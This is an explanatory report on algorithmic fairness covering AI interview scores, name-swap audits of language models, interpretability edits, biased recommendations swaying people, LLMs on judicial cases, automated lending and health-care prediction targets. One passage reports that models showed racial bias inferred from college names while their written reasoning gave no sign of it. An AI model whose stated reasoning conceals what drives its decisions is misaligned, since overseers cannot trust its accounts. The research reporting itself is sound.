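These figures don't show whether the recruiters underrated women or the AI overrated them. To find out which scores were more accurate, the researchers checked LinkedIn, a networking site where people list their jobs, about a year later. An applicant whose AI score was one standard deviation higher was 7 percentage points more likely to have found a new job, compared with 4 points for the human score. Adding the human score to the AI score barely improved the prediction.

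This favours the AI only modestly, because the two scores together explained about 2 percent of the variation in who found a new job. The vendor's interview platform served more than 60 percent of the Fortune 100 companies, so some of the employers that later hired these people may have used the same tool. In that case, the score would partly have been predicting hiring decisions that the tool itself had influenced. The game-based tests from pymetrics raised a similar concern about many employers relying on one vendor.

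The human scores also showed signs of noise. They drifted over the working day, and those given later predicted new jobs less well. Recruiters' ratings of the first answer had correlations above 0.8 with their ratings of the other four, compared with about 0.5 for the AI. Avery and colleagues interpret this as anchoring, in which a first impression influences later ratings.

### Name-swap audits of language models

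Researchers can test a language model for bias by adapting the method of sending employers fictitious applications. They show the model a job advertisement and an applicant's profile and ask whether the employer should call the applicant. Then they change only the name and ask again. If the model always gives the same answer to the same text, any difference between the two answers must be due to the name.

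Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, did this with 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. Each model saw 24,024 pairs of profiles, one with a distinctively white name and one with a distinctively Black name. If $b$ is the number of pairs in which only the white applicant gets a call, $c$ the number in which only the Black applicant does, and $N$ the total, the racial gap is

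$$\frac{b-c}{N}.$$

GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured white names by $(953-443)/24{,}024$, or 2.1 percentage points. Kline and colleagues found about the same gap among large American employers. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names, and nine significantly favoured Black names, by up to 3 points. Two of those nine results are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested.

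The pattern for sex was similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men, while ten of the 12 later models with results favoured women. The table gives four examples, in percentage points.

| Model | Released | Racial gap | Gap by sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2023 | 2.1 for white names | 1.9 for men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2024 | None detected | 5.8 for women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2025 | 1.0 for Black names | 2.1 for women |
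| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | None detected | None detected |

Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to train bias out of their models first overcorrected and then came closer to neutral. The OpenAI models fit this account, but several other recent models still favoured Black names, and the audit did not test the cause. A preference for Black or female names is still bias, because a name has no bearing on the job.

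Other audits have had mixed results. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four models on 210 résumés for 14 jobs and found little or no bias by race or Indian caste. Irrelevant details of the procedure mattered more. When a model had to choose between two résumés, their order affected its choice. The paper also cites a 2025 study in which several models gave women higher scores but Black men lower ones. An audit that reports only averages by race and by sex could miss that combination.

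A model may also treat men and women equally in its recommendations but describe them differently. In *Gender Bias in Generative AI-assisted Recruitment Processes*, Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 in August and September 2025 to suggest a suitable job and three adjectives for each of 24 invented profiles. The suggested jobs did not differ significantly by sex, but the model more often described women as empathetic or supportive, and men as influential or ambitious. The sample is small. Still, such descriptions may sway a recruiter who reads them, even if the candidates' scores are equal.

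Name-swap audits of language models, like audits of employers, can miss bias that works through another trait, such as a career break. They also do not show whether a model picks good workers.

### Prompts and changes inside the model

The simplest remedy is to tell the model not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that such instructions worked in simple tests but failed in more realistic ones. When they added details such as a description of the company's culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent of applicants, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, favouring Black over white applicants and women over men. Bias also arose when a model could infer race only from an applicant's college, and the model's written reasoning gave no sign of it.

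Karvonen and Marks had more success changing the model's internal representations. As a model reads a résumé, it turns the text into long lists of numbers. Researchers can compare these lists for résumés that differ only in the applicant's apparent race and find the direction $v$ in which they differ. They then give every résumé the same value $k$ in that direction. If $h$ is the original list and $v$ has length 1, the edited list is

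$$h' = h - (h\cdot v)\,v + k\,v.$$

For example, suppose two résumés produce the lists (3, 5) and (1, 5), and only the first number reflects race. With $k=2$, both become (2, 5), so the rest of the model receives the same input for both. In the tests, this method usually reduced the gaps to less than 1 point and always to less than 2.5 points, with little loss in the model's general performance.

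An employer can make this change only if it can access the model's internal numbers, which companies that sell models online usually do not provide. Newer models may need less correction, since the gaps in the 2026 audits were smaller. But Gao and colleagues did not tell the models to be highly selective, and such an instruction was one of the conditions under which Karvonen and Marks found the largest gaps. An employer should therefore audit a model with the prompt and selection rate it plans to use.

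### People who follow biased recommendations

Having a recruiter check the model's recommendations, as employers often say they will, helps only if the recruiter notices the bias. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose among applicants of different races for 16 occupations, with or without recommendations from a simulated AI. Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, participants chose applicants of each race about equally often. When the AI favoured one group, participants did too, in up to 90 percent of cases. Some could still be influenced even when they thought the recommendations were poor.

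This seems to conflict with the bail studies, where judges often overrode a score. The results probably differ because the researchers had matched the applicants' qualifications. Participants lost nothing by following the AI and had little else to base a choice on. The result is most relevant to large pools of similar applicants, where a small bias in the model can decide who gets an interview. Roy and colleagues cite the experiment to argue that organisations must examine the people and software together, because a human reviewer is not a dependable safeguard.

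Participants who first took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly a person links a group with a trait, were 13 percent more likely to choose applicants who did not fit the stereotype for the job. This is more promising than most bias training results, but it comes from a single session with no real jobs at stake.

### Language models and judges on the same legal cases

Researchers can check a hiring tool's assessments against later events, such as whether a new employee stays, but in most legal disputes no later event shows who was right. They have therefore tested whether judges and language models respond to the facts the law treats as relevant and ignore the others.

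Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had already decided in an earlier experiment. The four versions of the case varied whether the defendant was sympathetic, which had no legal bearing on the appeal, and whether precedent supported or went against the lower court's decision. Sympathy for the defendant swayed the judges, while precedent had no detectable effect on them. GPT-4o, like law students in the same experiment, was swayed by precedent but not detectably by sympathy. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make the model decide more like a judge, but none worked.

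*Silicon Formalism* (2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5, on a question that 61 federal judges had already answered about which state's law should apply to a car accident. GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time, while the judges did so 52 percent of the time. Neither the model nor the judges favoured the more sympathetic party, so judges do not always respond to sympathy.

There is a good case for calling the model's behaviour an improvement, because people in the same legal position should get the same result whether or not the judge likes them. In the war crimes experiment, the judges' written reasons did not mention the defendant's personal qualities. A losing party can't appeal against an influence that the judge never discloses and may not notice.

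In the judges' defence, they sometimes depart from a rule because following it would be unjust. Legislators can't foresee every situation, and many legal standards deliberately leave room for judgement. In the car accident experiment, some judges had to apply a flexible standard rather than a fixed rule, so not every departure from the expected answer was clearly a mistake. The model's resemblance to law students may also mean it lacks something judges learn from experience. But this defence is stronger for mercy in sentencing than for the war crimes appeal, where the defendant's bid for sympathy was irrelevant to the legal question.

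The experiments cover only two disputes, each with a short, tidy file and a clear legal issue. Real judges must also decide which witness to believe and which facts matter, and a model that applies rules faithfully may be poor at both. Llama 3 was harsher than the judges in Wisconsin when it set bail from a defendant's record, with no precise rule to follow. If every court used the same model, they would all repeat its errors, as employers do when they share a hiring algorithm.

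## Loan officers compared with automated lending

Lenders can check their decisions against repayment, a kind of measure most courts lack. In two studies that compare loan officers with machines, the machines would have been fairer. US banks that automated their processing of pandemic loans roughly doubled the share that went to Black-owned firms. In Britain, a model trained on long-run profit could have removed a lender's bias against immigrants and older people. But US mortgage lenders that rely on algorithms have still charged Black and Latino borrowers more than others with the same risk, and a more accurate credit model can widen the gaps between groups. The data in all these studies end by early 2021, so they don't show how today's language models would lend.

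### Pandemic loans with no credit risk

The Paycheck Protection Program lent about 800 billion dollars to US businesses during the COVID-19 pandemic. Private lenders decided which firms to serve, but the government fixed the terms and guaranteed every loan in full. A lender lost nothing if the borrower defaulted, so it had no financial reason to use race to predict credit risk. But lenders had far more applications than they could process, so they had to choose which to handle first.

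*Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (Howell, Kuchler and colleagues, 2024) examines 4.2 million loans made between 3 April 2020 and 23 February 2021. Many business owners had not reported their race, so the researchers predicted it, mainly from names and locations. Among owners who had reported their race, 84 percent of those predicted to be Black described themselves as Black.

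Fintechs, online lenders with highly automated systems, made 26.5 percent of their loans to Black-owned firms. The figure was 6.2 percent at the four largest banks and 3.3 percent at small banks, which relied most on manual work. These differences could reflect which firms applied to which lenders, so Howell and colleagues also looked at 20 small and medium-sized banks that automated during the programme. Customers mostly saw the same website as before, but outside software now read their documents, checked for fraud and eligibility, and made the decision.

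At these banks, the average share of loans to Black-owned firms rose from 4.4 percent before automation to 12 percent after. Some of that rise would have happened anyway, because Black-owned firms received a growing share of loans across the whole programme. Howell and colleagues therefore subtracted the change over the same weeks at similar banks that did not automate, which left an increase of 6.0 percentage points. In the three months before automation, the share had followed the same trend at both sets of banks.

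The public data list loans but not applications. If a bank used its new capacity to accept firms that had never been its customers, its applicants may have changed along with its treatment of them.

### Separating discrimination from other causes

Automation could help Black-owned firms even if no loan officer was biased. Their average loan was about 24,000 dollars, compared with 110,000 dollars for white-owned firms. Lenders received a 5 percent fee on loans of these sizes, or about 1,200 dollars for the smaller loan and 5,500 dollars for the larger. If each application takes hours of manual work, the smaller loan is hardly worth processing. Banks also have fewer branches in minority neighbourhoods, which matters less when firms apply online. After Howell and colleagues adjusted for loan size, postcode, industry and type of business, the effect of automation fell from 6.0 to 4.3 percentage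 points, still nearly as large as the original share.

The paper's best evidence on the rest comes from Lendio, a website that forwarded applications to about 300 lenders. Applicants could not choose their lender, and among firms of similar size and location the assignment was close to random. The table covers applications up to November 2020 and compares Black-owned firms with otherwise similar firms.

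| Lendio sent the application only to | Share of all applicants who got a loan from that lender | Black-owned firms' chance of a loan from that lender | Black-owned firms' chance of getting no loan anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fintechs | 24% | No difference | 0.6 points higher |
| Conventional lenders | 32% | 3.9 points lower | 5.8 points higher |
| Small banks | 38% | 5.6 points lower | 6.8 points higher |

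Fintechs made loans to a smaller share of applicants than the banks did, so they were not simply approving everyone. The last column shows that some of the firms that banks refused never found another lender.

Howell and colleagues then tested whether prejudice was a likely cause. They used six measures of anti-Black feeling or segregation in an area, including racist Google searches and implicit association tests. Automation raised lending to Black-owned firms more in areas that scored higher, although the difference was statistically significant for only four of the measures. When bias was measured by the implicit association test, the effect was about 20 percent larger in an area one standard deviation above average. This is consistent with prejudice among bank staff, but the evidence is indirect because the measures describe the local population, not the people who handled the loans.

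Other explanations accounted for the racial gap less well. Banks favoured their own customers, but comparing firms with accounts at the same bank left the gap unchanged. Adjusting for firms' recent card sales did not change it either. Howell and colleagues also found no evidence that fraud explained the gap, which matters because an automated lender with lax screening could appear fair by approving fraudulent applications.

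The effect may be smaller in normal times. During the pandemic, a bank that ignored a Black-owned firm could serve an equally profitable white-owned firm from the queue instead, so discrimination cost the bank almost nothing. One of the researchers worked for Ocrolus, which processes documents for fintechs and supplied some of the data, and another was an unpaid contractor there.

### Automating a process without learning a policy

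These banks automated a process rather than adopting a learned policy. The software confirmed that a firm had a payroll, calculated the loan amount and checked the application against the government's rules. Some of these systems may have used machine learning to read a handwritten payslip, but they did not need to predict who would repay because the loans were fully guaranteed.

The study therefore supports taking discretion away from staff and making small loans cheaper to process, but it provides no evidence that a rule fitted to past lending would be fair. Unlike an eligibility check, a model trained on a bank's old approvals imitates past decisions, so it could learn to give Black-owned firms lower priority.

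### A bonus that produced bias

The British study, *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues, 2021), did test a learned policy. It examined a company that made small, short-term loans at annual interest rates averaging about 600 percent. The data cover 45,507 first-time applications to the company's branches between May 2012 and December 2014. Employees called examiners approved or refused each applicant on the spot but could not change the price or other terms.

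Branches assigned applicants to examiners by rotation, so Dobbie and colleagues could apply the outcome test to marginal applicants, as in the bail studies. Over the whole relationship, the company earned an average of £197 from marginal applicants born in Britain and £570 more from marginal immigrants. It earned an average of £340 from marginal younger applicants and £348 more from marginal older ones. The examiners were therefore holding immigrants and older people to a higher standard. Dobbie and colleagues found no such difference between men and women.

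The likely cause was the examiners' bonus, which rose with the number of loans they made and fell with the number that defaulted in the first few months. But the company made most of its money over the next year or two, as customers borrowed again or "topped up" their loans. Immigrants and older people were more likely to default early than other applicants who were equally profitable in the long run. Dobbie and colleagues suggest that these applicants had less cash to fall back on when a bill arrived or their income dropped.

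In the study's model, an applicant from group $g$ has an expected long-run profit of $L$ and an expected short-run result of $\beta_g L$. The bonus pays the examiner $b$ for each unit of the short-run result, and $t$ is the smallest reward for which the examiner will approve a loan. The examiner approves if

$$b\,\beta_g L \ge t, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad L \ge \frac{t}{b\,\beta_g}.$$

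If $t/b$ is £100 and $\beta_g$ is 0.5 for people born in Britain and 0.25 for immigrants, the examiner will approve the first group when the expected profit is at least £200, and the second only when it is at least £400. An examiner with no prejudice would produce this bias just by responding to the bonus. Competition between lenders would not necessarily remove it, because rivals that paid their staff the same way would make the same mistakes.

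If the bonus was the cause, marginal applicants from different groups should have defaulted early at the same rate. Dobbie and colleagues found no statistically significant differences, but the test was weak. Marginal older applicants defaulted 14 percentage points less often than younger ones, with a standard error of 10 points, so the examiners may also have been somewhat prejudiced against older applicants. The gap for immigrants was only 2.5 points. The company also matched immigrants with examiners from the same background, which makes simple hostility a less plausible explanation.

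### Training the model on long-run profit

Dobbie and colleagues next trained boosted decision trees to predict the long-run profit from each applicant, and a second model to predict early default. They tested both models as in the New York bail study, by simulating extra refusals among applicants approved by the most lenient fifth of examiners. The table shows the results of raising the refusal rate by 8.5 percentage points, the difference between the most lenient fifth of examiners and the next fifth.

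| Who chooses the extra refusals | Change in long-run profit per applicant | Fall in early default |
|---|---|---|
| Examiners | −£29 | 2.3 points |
| Credit score | +£9 | 0.5 points |
| Model without nationality, age or sex | +£33 | 3.9 points |
| Model with all the data | +£38 | 4.8 points |

The stricter examiners reduced defaults but turned away so many profitable customers that the company would have earned more by refusing people at random. Dobbie and colleagues describe the examiners as nearly as good as the model at reducing default, which overstates their performance because the model's reduction was twice as large. Still, the examiners did much better at reducing default, which affected their bonus, than at increasing profit, which mattered to the company.

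The profit model showed no sign of the examiners' bias. When it predicted the same profit for applicants of different nationality, age or sex, the actual profits were also similar. The law restricts lenders' use of these three characteristics, and leaving them out of the model cost only £5 per applicant.

Dobbie and colleagues estimate that profit would have risen by £55 per applicant, or 21 percent, if the model had made every decision. For marginal decisions alone, they estimate a gain of £163, or 61 percent. These estimates are less reliable than the figures in the table because they assume the model correctly predicted profits for people who never received a loan.

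The improvement depended on the target variable. A model trained only to avoid early default would probably have refused many of the same profitable immigrants. The company could also have tried to correct the bonus, but 62 percent of examiners left within six months, too soon to pay them for long-run results. Using a model avoids this problem because it doesn't need a bonus. Khoei, an economist at the University of Kentucky, cites work by Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2024) in which automated underwriting raised lenders' profits partly by reducing conflicts of interest between staff and employer.

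A fairer decision by the lender may not help the borrower. About 35 percent of first loans ended in default, and Dobbie and colleagues could not tell whether easier access to such expensive credit would have left immigrants better off.

### Price gaps in algorithmic mortgages

The British model chose whom to lend to at a price the company had already set. When an algorithm also sets the price, pursuing profit can create a price gap between groups, because a lender can earn more by charging extra to people who are unlikely to look for another lender.

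In *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022) looked for such gaps in US mortgages. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-backed companies, buy many of these loans, take on the default risk and charge lenders a set price for it. If two borrowers fall in the same risk category but pay different interest rates, default risk can't explain the difference.

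Black and Latino borrowers together paid over 450 million dollars a year extra. On loans backed by these companies, the gap was about as large at fintechs as at other lenders. Among loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, fintechs had smaller gaps on those issued from 2009 to 2015 and on refinancing loans from 2018 and 2019.

An earlier version, Bartlett and colleagues (2019), put the gap at 7.9 hundredths of a percentage point for home purchase loans, or about 240 dollars a year on a 300,000-dollar mortgage. They suggested that algorithms may charge more where competition is weak, or identify borrowers who shop around less. An algorithm can do either without knowing anyone's race, and this would raise prices for Black and Latino borrowers if they have fewer lenders nearby or compare fewer offers.

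In the same 2019 version, Bartlett and colleagues estimated that discrimination led to the rejection of at least 740,000 minority applications between 2009 and 2015, but they found no discrimination in fintechs' approvals. A lender can therefore discriminate in what it charges borrowers even if it doesn't discriminate in which loans it approves.

Evidence also suggests that bias among loan officers now accounts for only a small part of the gap in mortgage refusals between minority and white applicants. In 2018 and 2019, lenders refused about 18 percent of Black applicants, more than twice the rate for white applicants. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, compares lenders' decisions with recommendations from automated systems that do not use race. Differences in credit scores, debt and other recorded risks explained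 all but 1 to 2 percentage points of the gap, and risks missing from the data explained at least some of the rest. The automated systems also approved minority applicants less often than white applicants, so replacing loan officers with these systems would leave most of the gap in place.

### How better predictions can widen gaps

A more accurate model can make the gap between groups larger. Suppose two groups of 100 people apply for loans, and a bank's old model predicts an 11 percent risk of default for everyone, the average for all 200. The new model uses more data and correctly separates people with a 5 percent risk from people with a 20 percent risk. The bank lends to anyone whose predicted risk is 12 percent or less.

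| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a 5% risk | 80 | 40 |
| People with a 20% risk | 20 | 60 |
| Average risk under the old model | 11% | 11% |
| Average risk under the new model | 8% | 14% |
| Approved under the old model | 100 | 100 |
| Approved under the new model | 80 | 40 |

The new model is more accurate for both groups, but the gap in approval rates grows from zero to 40 percentage points. If the bank sets interest rates by predicted risk, the average rate will fall for group A and rise for group B. The old model in effect made safe borrowers subsidise risky ones, and group B had more risky borrowers.

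*Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) compares traditional models with machine learning on US mortgages issued from 2009 to 2013. Machine learning predicted default better, but Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to benefit from the change. In a simulated market, it also increased the differences in interest rates between groups. Fuster and colleagues attributed most of the effect to the machine learning model's ability to fit more complicated relationships between borrowers' finances and default, rather than to the model using combinations of other facts as a proxy for race.

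The gap can widen without making anyone worse off. If the bank in the example had a limit of 10 percent, the old model would have refused all 200 people. The new one would approve 80 from group A and 40 from group B, creating the same 40-point gap even though nobody would lose a loan. A regulator judging a new credit model therefore needs to know both the size of the gap and how many people in each group gain or lose from the model. Under disparate-impact law, it may also matter whether another model could predict about as well with a smaller gap.

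## How the choice of what to predict creates or removes bias in health care

The British lender's model avoided the examiners' bias because it predicted long-run profit rather than early default. In American health care, the choice of what to predict has both created and reduced bias. A widely used algorithm that predicted patients' costs instead of their illness steered extra care away from Black patients who needed it. In a study of knee X-rays, a model that predicted patients' own reports of pain explained far more of the racial gap in pain than radiologists' grades did. A third model predicted the results of heart tests and showed that doctors were testing many of the wrong patients.

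*Ground(less) Truth* (2023) uses the general term "target variable bias" for systematic differences between the outcome people care about and the record a model learns to predict. For example, a model may learn to predict rearrests instead of crime, or hiring decisions instead of ability.

### Cost as a stand-in for illness

Many US health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, such tools assess roughly 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one such tool at a large academic hospital, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015.

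The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and past costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs for the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their predicted costs were above the 97th percentile, and asked family doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The algorithm predicted costs well for both groups. Among the 5 percent of patients with the highest scores, subsequent costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, while white patients had 3.8.

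The two results fit together because illness adds to costs only if the patient gets treatment. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients. Everyone in the sample had insurance, but some may have lacked transport or time off work, or had less trust in doctors. Doctors may also have treated Black patients differently. Black patients had less surgery and specialist care, and more emergency visits and dialysis. A model that predicts cost accurately will therefore tend to give a Black patient a lower score than an equally ill white patient, even if it does not use race.

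### A perfect model of a biased record

Suppose each chronic condition leads to $2,000 of care a year for a white patient and $1,500 for a Black patient. A programme has three places, and a model predicts every patient's cost exactly.

| Patient | Chronic conditions | Cost, predicted and actual (dollars) | Place if ranked by cost | Place if ranked by illness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (white) | 5 | 10,000 | Yes | Yes |
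| B (white) | 4 | 8,000 | Yes | No |
| C (white) | 3 | 6,000 | No | No |
| D (Black) | 6 | 9,000 | Yes | Yes |
| E (Black) | 5 | 7,500 | No | Yes |
| F (Black) | 4 | 6,000 | No | No |

Ranking by cost gives B a place ahead of E, who is sicker. The scores would still pass a calibration test on costs, since C and F have the same score and cost the same, although F has one more condition. If a group's care costs $k$ per condition, a member with score $s$ has $s/k$ conditions, so at any given score the Black patients here are a third sicker ($2{,}000/1{,}500 = 1.33$). More data or a better algorithm would not help, because the cost predictions are already perfect. Predicting the number of conditions instead of cost would give the place to E.

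### Changing the target

Obermeyer and colleagues tried this on the hospital's records. They trained three models that differed only in the target. The table describes the 3 percent of patients each model scored highest.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
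| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the share of Black patients selected, while the models' overall performance changed much less. Avoidable cost would be a better target than total cost even for a hospital that mainly wants to save money. The cost model found the most expensive patients, but Obermeyer and colleagues point out that these programmes work mainly by preventing emergencies and do not reduce costs across the board.

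The study's abstract gives a larger figure: removing the bias would raise the Black share of patients identified for the programme from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. That estimate comes from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. The simulation used patients' actual health, which isn't available when a model makes its predictions, so 26.7 percent is a better guide to what changing the prediction target could achieve.

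The problem extends beyond one hospital. *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (Singh and Natesan Ramamurthy, 2019) found that care-management models trained on a national survey also inherited the racial bias in spending.

A later guide to algorithmic bias by Obermeyer and others, quoted in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021), advises developers to focus on the target, because a model that predicts a biased target will be biased "regardless" of its inputs. The inputs can still affect how much harm the bias does. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* compared a simple and a complex cost model on data released with the hospital study. The simple model found more high-need patients at every programme size, because the complex one was better at finding people who would be expensive,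 and they were not always the most ill. A hospital that has only cost data may therefore do better with fewer inputs.

### Doctors who saw the cost score

The algorithm did not enrol most patients by itself, so doctors had a chance to correct it. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those who joined the programme. If the hospital had enrolled the same proportion of patients at each score but picked them at random, the share would have been 18.3 percent. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

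Doctors also seem to have done no better than random selection at finding the sickest patients within each band of scores. The people enrolled had 3.3 percent of all active chronic conditions, compared with 3.4 percent under random selection. Enrolling those with the worst predicted health in each band would have raised that figure to 6.4 percent and the share of enrolled people who were Black to 26.9 percent. Doctors' judgement does not explain all of the shortfall, because enrolment also depended on administrative rules, such as excluding people in nursing homes.

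### Predicting pain instead of a radiologist's grade

Black patients with knee osteoarthritis report more pain than white patients whose X-rays look equally bad to a radiologist. According to Stanford HAI, this led some people to wonder whether the extra pain came from outside the knee, such as from stress. In 2021 a team that included Obermeyer and Sendhil Mullainathan, an economist who had also worked on the cost study, tested whether radiologists' grades were missing something in the knee.

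Radiologists usually grade these X-rays from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which dates from the 1950s and was based on white British patients. The researchers used X-rays of 4,172 American patients who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. The patients enrolled between 2004 and 2006 and were followed for four years. The researchers trained a neural network on 2,877 of them to predict from a knee X-ray how much pain the patient reported in that knee, then tested the network on the other 1,295.

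| Groups compared | Gap in pain (100-point scale) | Share explained by radiologists' grades | Share explained by the network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 points | 9% | 43% |
| Lower and higher income | 4.2 points | 16% | 32% |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 points | 8% | 30% |

"Explained" here means that the gap shrinks among knees with the same grade or score. Black patients' pain was still 9.7 points worse among knees with the same grade, and 6.1 points worse among knees with the same network score. Neither measure predicts an individual's pain well, since the network accounted for 16 percent of the variation in pain and the grades for 10 percent.

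To see why the target mattered, suppose two kinds of damage hurt equally and both show up on an X-ray, but the grading manual lists only one. A network trained on radiologists' grades will learn to ignore the unlisted kind, and the better it predicts the grades, the more completely it will ignore that damage. A network trained on pain will learn to count both. If the unlisted damage is more common in Black patients, only the network trained on pain will account for their extra pain.

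The team could not identify the signal the real network used to predict pain. The network relied mostly on the joint and the area around it, as a radiologist would. But its score predicted pain just as strongly after the team adjusted for 19 features that radiologists record, such as bony growths and narrowing of the joint, so the signal must include something other than those features.

Patients with higher grades are more likely to get knee replacements. In a simulation, the team replaced the grade with the network's score but kept the total number of knees classed as severe the same. The share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for surgery rose from 11 to 22 percent.

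### Bias in the better target

Reported pain is subjective, so it may carry its own biases. People may describe the same pain differently, and stress may make pain worse. But the network's only input was the X-ray, so it can't predict pain whose cause leaves no trace in the image. Any part of the racial gap that comes from such pain stays in the unexplained 57 percent.

This defence fails if the network can recognise Black patients from their X-rays, because it might then simply learn to predict more pain for them. Researchers call this shortcut learning. A team at Dartmouth Health showed how easily it can happen by training networks on knee X-rays from the same national collection to predict whether patients drank beer or ate refried beans. The networks were surprisingly accurate, although a knee can't show either habit. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*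 reports that they were ResNet18 networks, the type the pain study also used.

The best evidence against a shortcut comes from a version of the pain network trained without any Black patients. It could not have learned that Black patients report more pain, yet it explained roughly a fifth of the racial gap, 2.3 times as much as the grades did. Networks trained on equally large but diverse sets of patients explained 4.9 times as much as the grades. The researchers attribute the difference to the wider range of knees in the diverse sets, but a shortcut could account for part of it. When they trained networks on four of the five clinics and tested them on the fifth, the networks explained an average of 31 percent of the racial gap, compared with 7 percent for the grades. The 43 percent may therefore be somewhat too high, but the network still explained much more of the gap than the grades did.

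Diagnoses can be biased too. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes a model trained to predict whether a doctor has diagnosed diabetes. It underestimates the risk of having the disease for every group, but most for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, who may be less likely to be diagnosed when they have it. The count of chronic conditions in the cost study also depends on diagnoses. If doctors missed more illness in Black patients, the true gap at the 97th percentile was larger than the recorded 4.8 conditions against 3.8, and a model trained on that count would still underestimate how sick Black patients are. Laboratory results and vital signs, which depend less on a doctor's opinion, also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score, with higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes.

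A model trained on accurate records can still predict the wrong thing for the decision at hand. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) discusses a model that predicted a lower risk of dying from pneumonia for patients with asthma. These patients had often gone straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. A doctor deciding whom to admit needs to know who would be in danger without special treatment. If a hospital had used the model's predictions to send people home, it would have denied patients with asthma the care that had lowered their risk.

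### Testing for heart attacks

Emergency doctors must decide which patients to test for a blocked heart artery. *Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2019) studied 246,265 emergency visits to a leading US hospital between January 2010 and May 2015. In 2.9 percent of visits, doctors ordered a stress test or a catheterisation, in which a cardiologist inserts an instrument into the arteries to look for a blockage.

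Mullainathan and Obermeyer trained a model to predict whether a test would lead to a stent or bypass surgery, rather than whom doctors would choose to test. These treatments followed 14.6 percent of tests. Choosing this target let the researchers look for two kinds of error.

Over-testing is easier to measure than under-testing, because tested patients have results. Testing cost an average of 89,714 dollars per year of life saved, but the cost ranged from 46,017 dollars for the fifth of tested patients with the highest predicted risk to 1.35 million dollars for the fifth with the lowest. The average was below 150,000 dollars per year of life, a common limit for value for money, but about 62 percent of tests exceeded that limit.

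Under-testing is harder to establish because of selective labels. Doctors tested only 38 percent of patients in the highest-risk group, but they had often seen something reassuring in the rest. When Mullainathan and Obermeyer added data from electrocardiograms (ECGs), which doctors see but the main model did not use, predicted risk fell for all of the highest-risk untested patients who had an ECG on file.

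They therefore looked at what happened to the untested patients over the next 30 days instead of guessing what the missing tests would have shown. Among the 0.15 percent of these patients in the highest-risk group, 15.6 percent died or had a serious heart problem. Clinical guidelines recommend considering a test when that risk reaches 2 percent. Doctors seem to have overlooked the risk in some patients, though they might have left others untested as too frail for treatment. Doctors give an ECG, which is quick and cheap, to anyone they suspect of heart trouble, yet in a somewhat wider high-risk group, 4.3 percent of the untested patients without an ECG also died or had a serious heart problem.

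The hospital tested more patients on some shifts than on others, which created a natural experiment. Arriving on a high-testing shift made no detectable difference to patients' health on average. Among the highest-risk patients, however, deaths within a year were about 2.5 percentage points, or about a third, lower on the shifts with the most testing than on those with the least. Better care in other ways on those shifts could also explain this, but it should then have helped lower-risk patients too.

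Doctors seem to have relied on too few facts. A model with 49 variables best matched their decisions, while the model that best predicted test results used 224. Doctors also gave too much weight to chest pain, the classic symptom. At the same predicted risk, patients with chest pain were 16 percentage points more likely to be tested. Doctors tested women and older people slightly more than their risk justified, and Hispanic patients slightly less.

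Telling doctors to order fewer tests would not correct these errors, because doctors on low-testing shifts also test fewer high-risk patients. In a cautious simulation of better targeting, the number of tests fell by 47 percent, and 29 percent of the remaining tests went to patients whom doctors currently do not test.

The model's target could still be biased, because giving someone a stent is a doctor's decision. If cardiologists were less likely to treat one group for the same blockage, the model would underestimate that group's risk. The evidence of under-testing is less vulnerable to this because it relies on what happened to patients later. But the hospital's records would miss a later heart problem if the patient went to a different health system, unless the problem was fatal.

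### From old records to patient care

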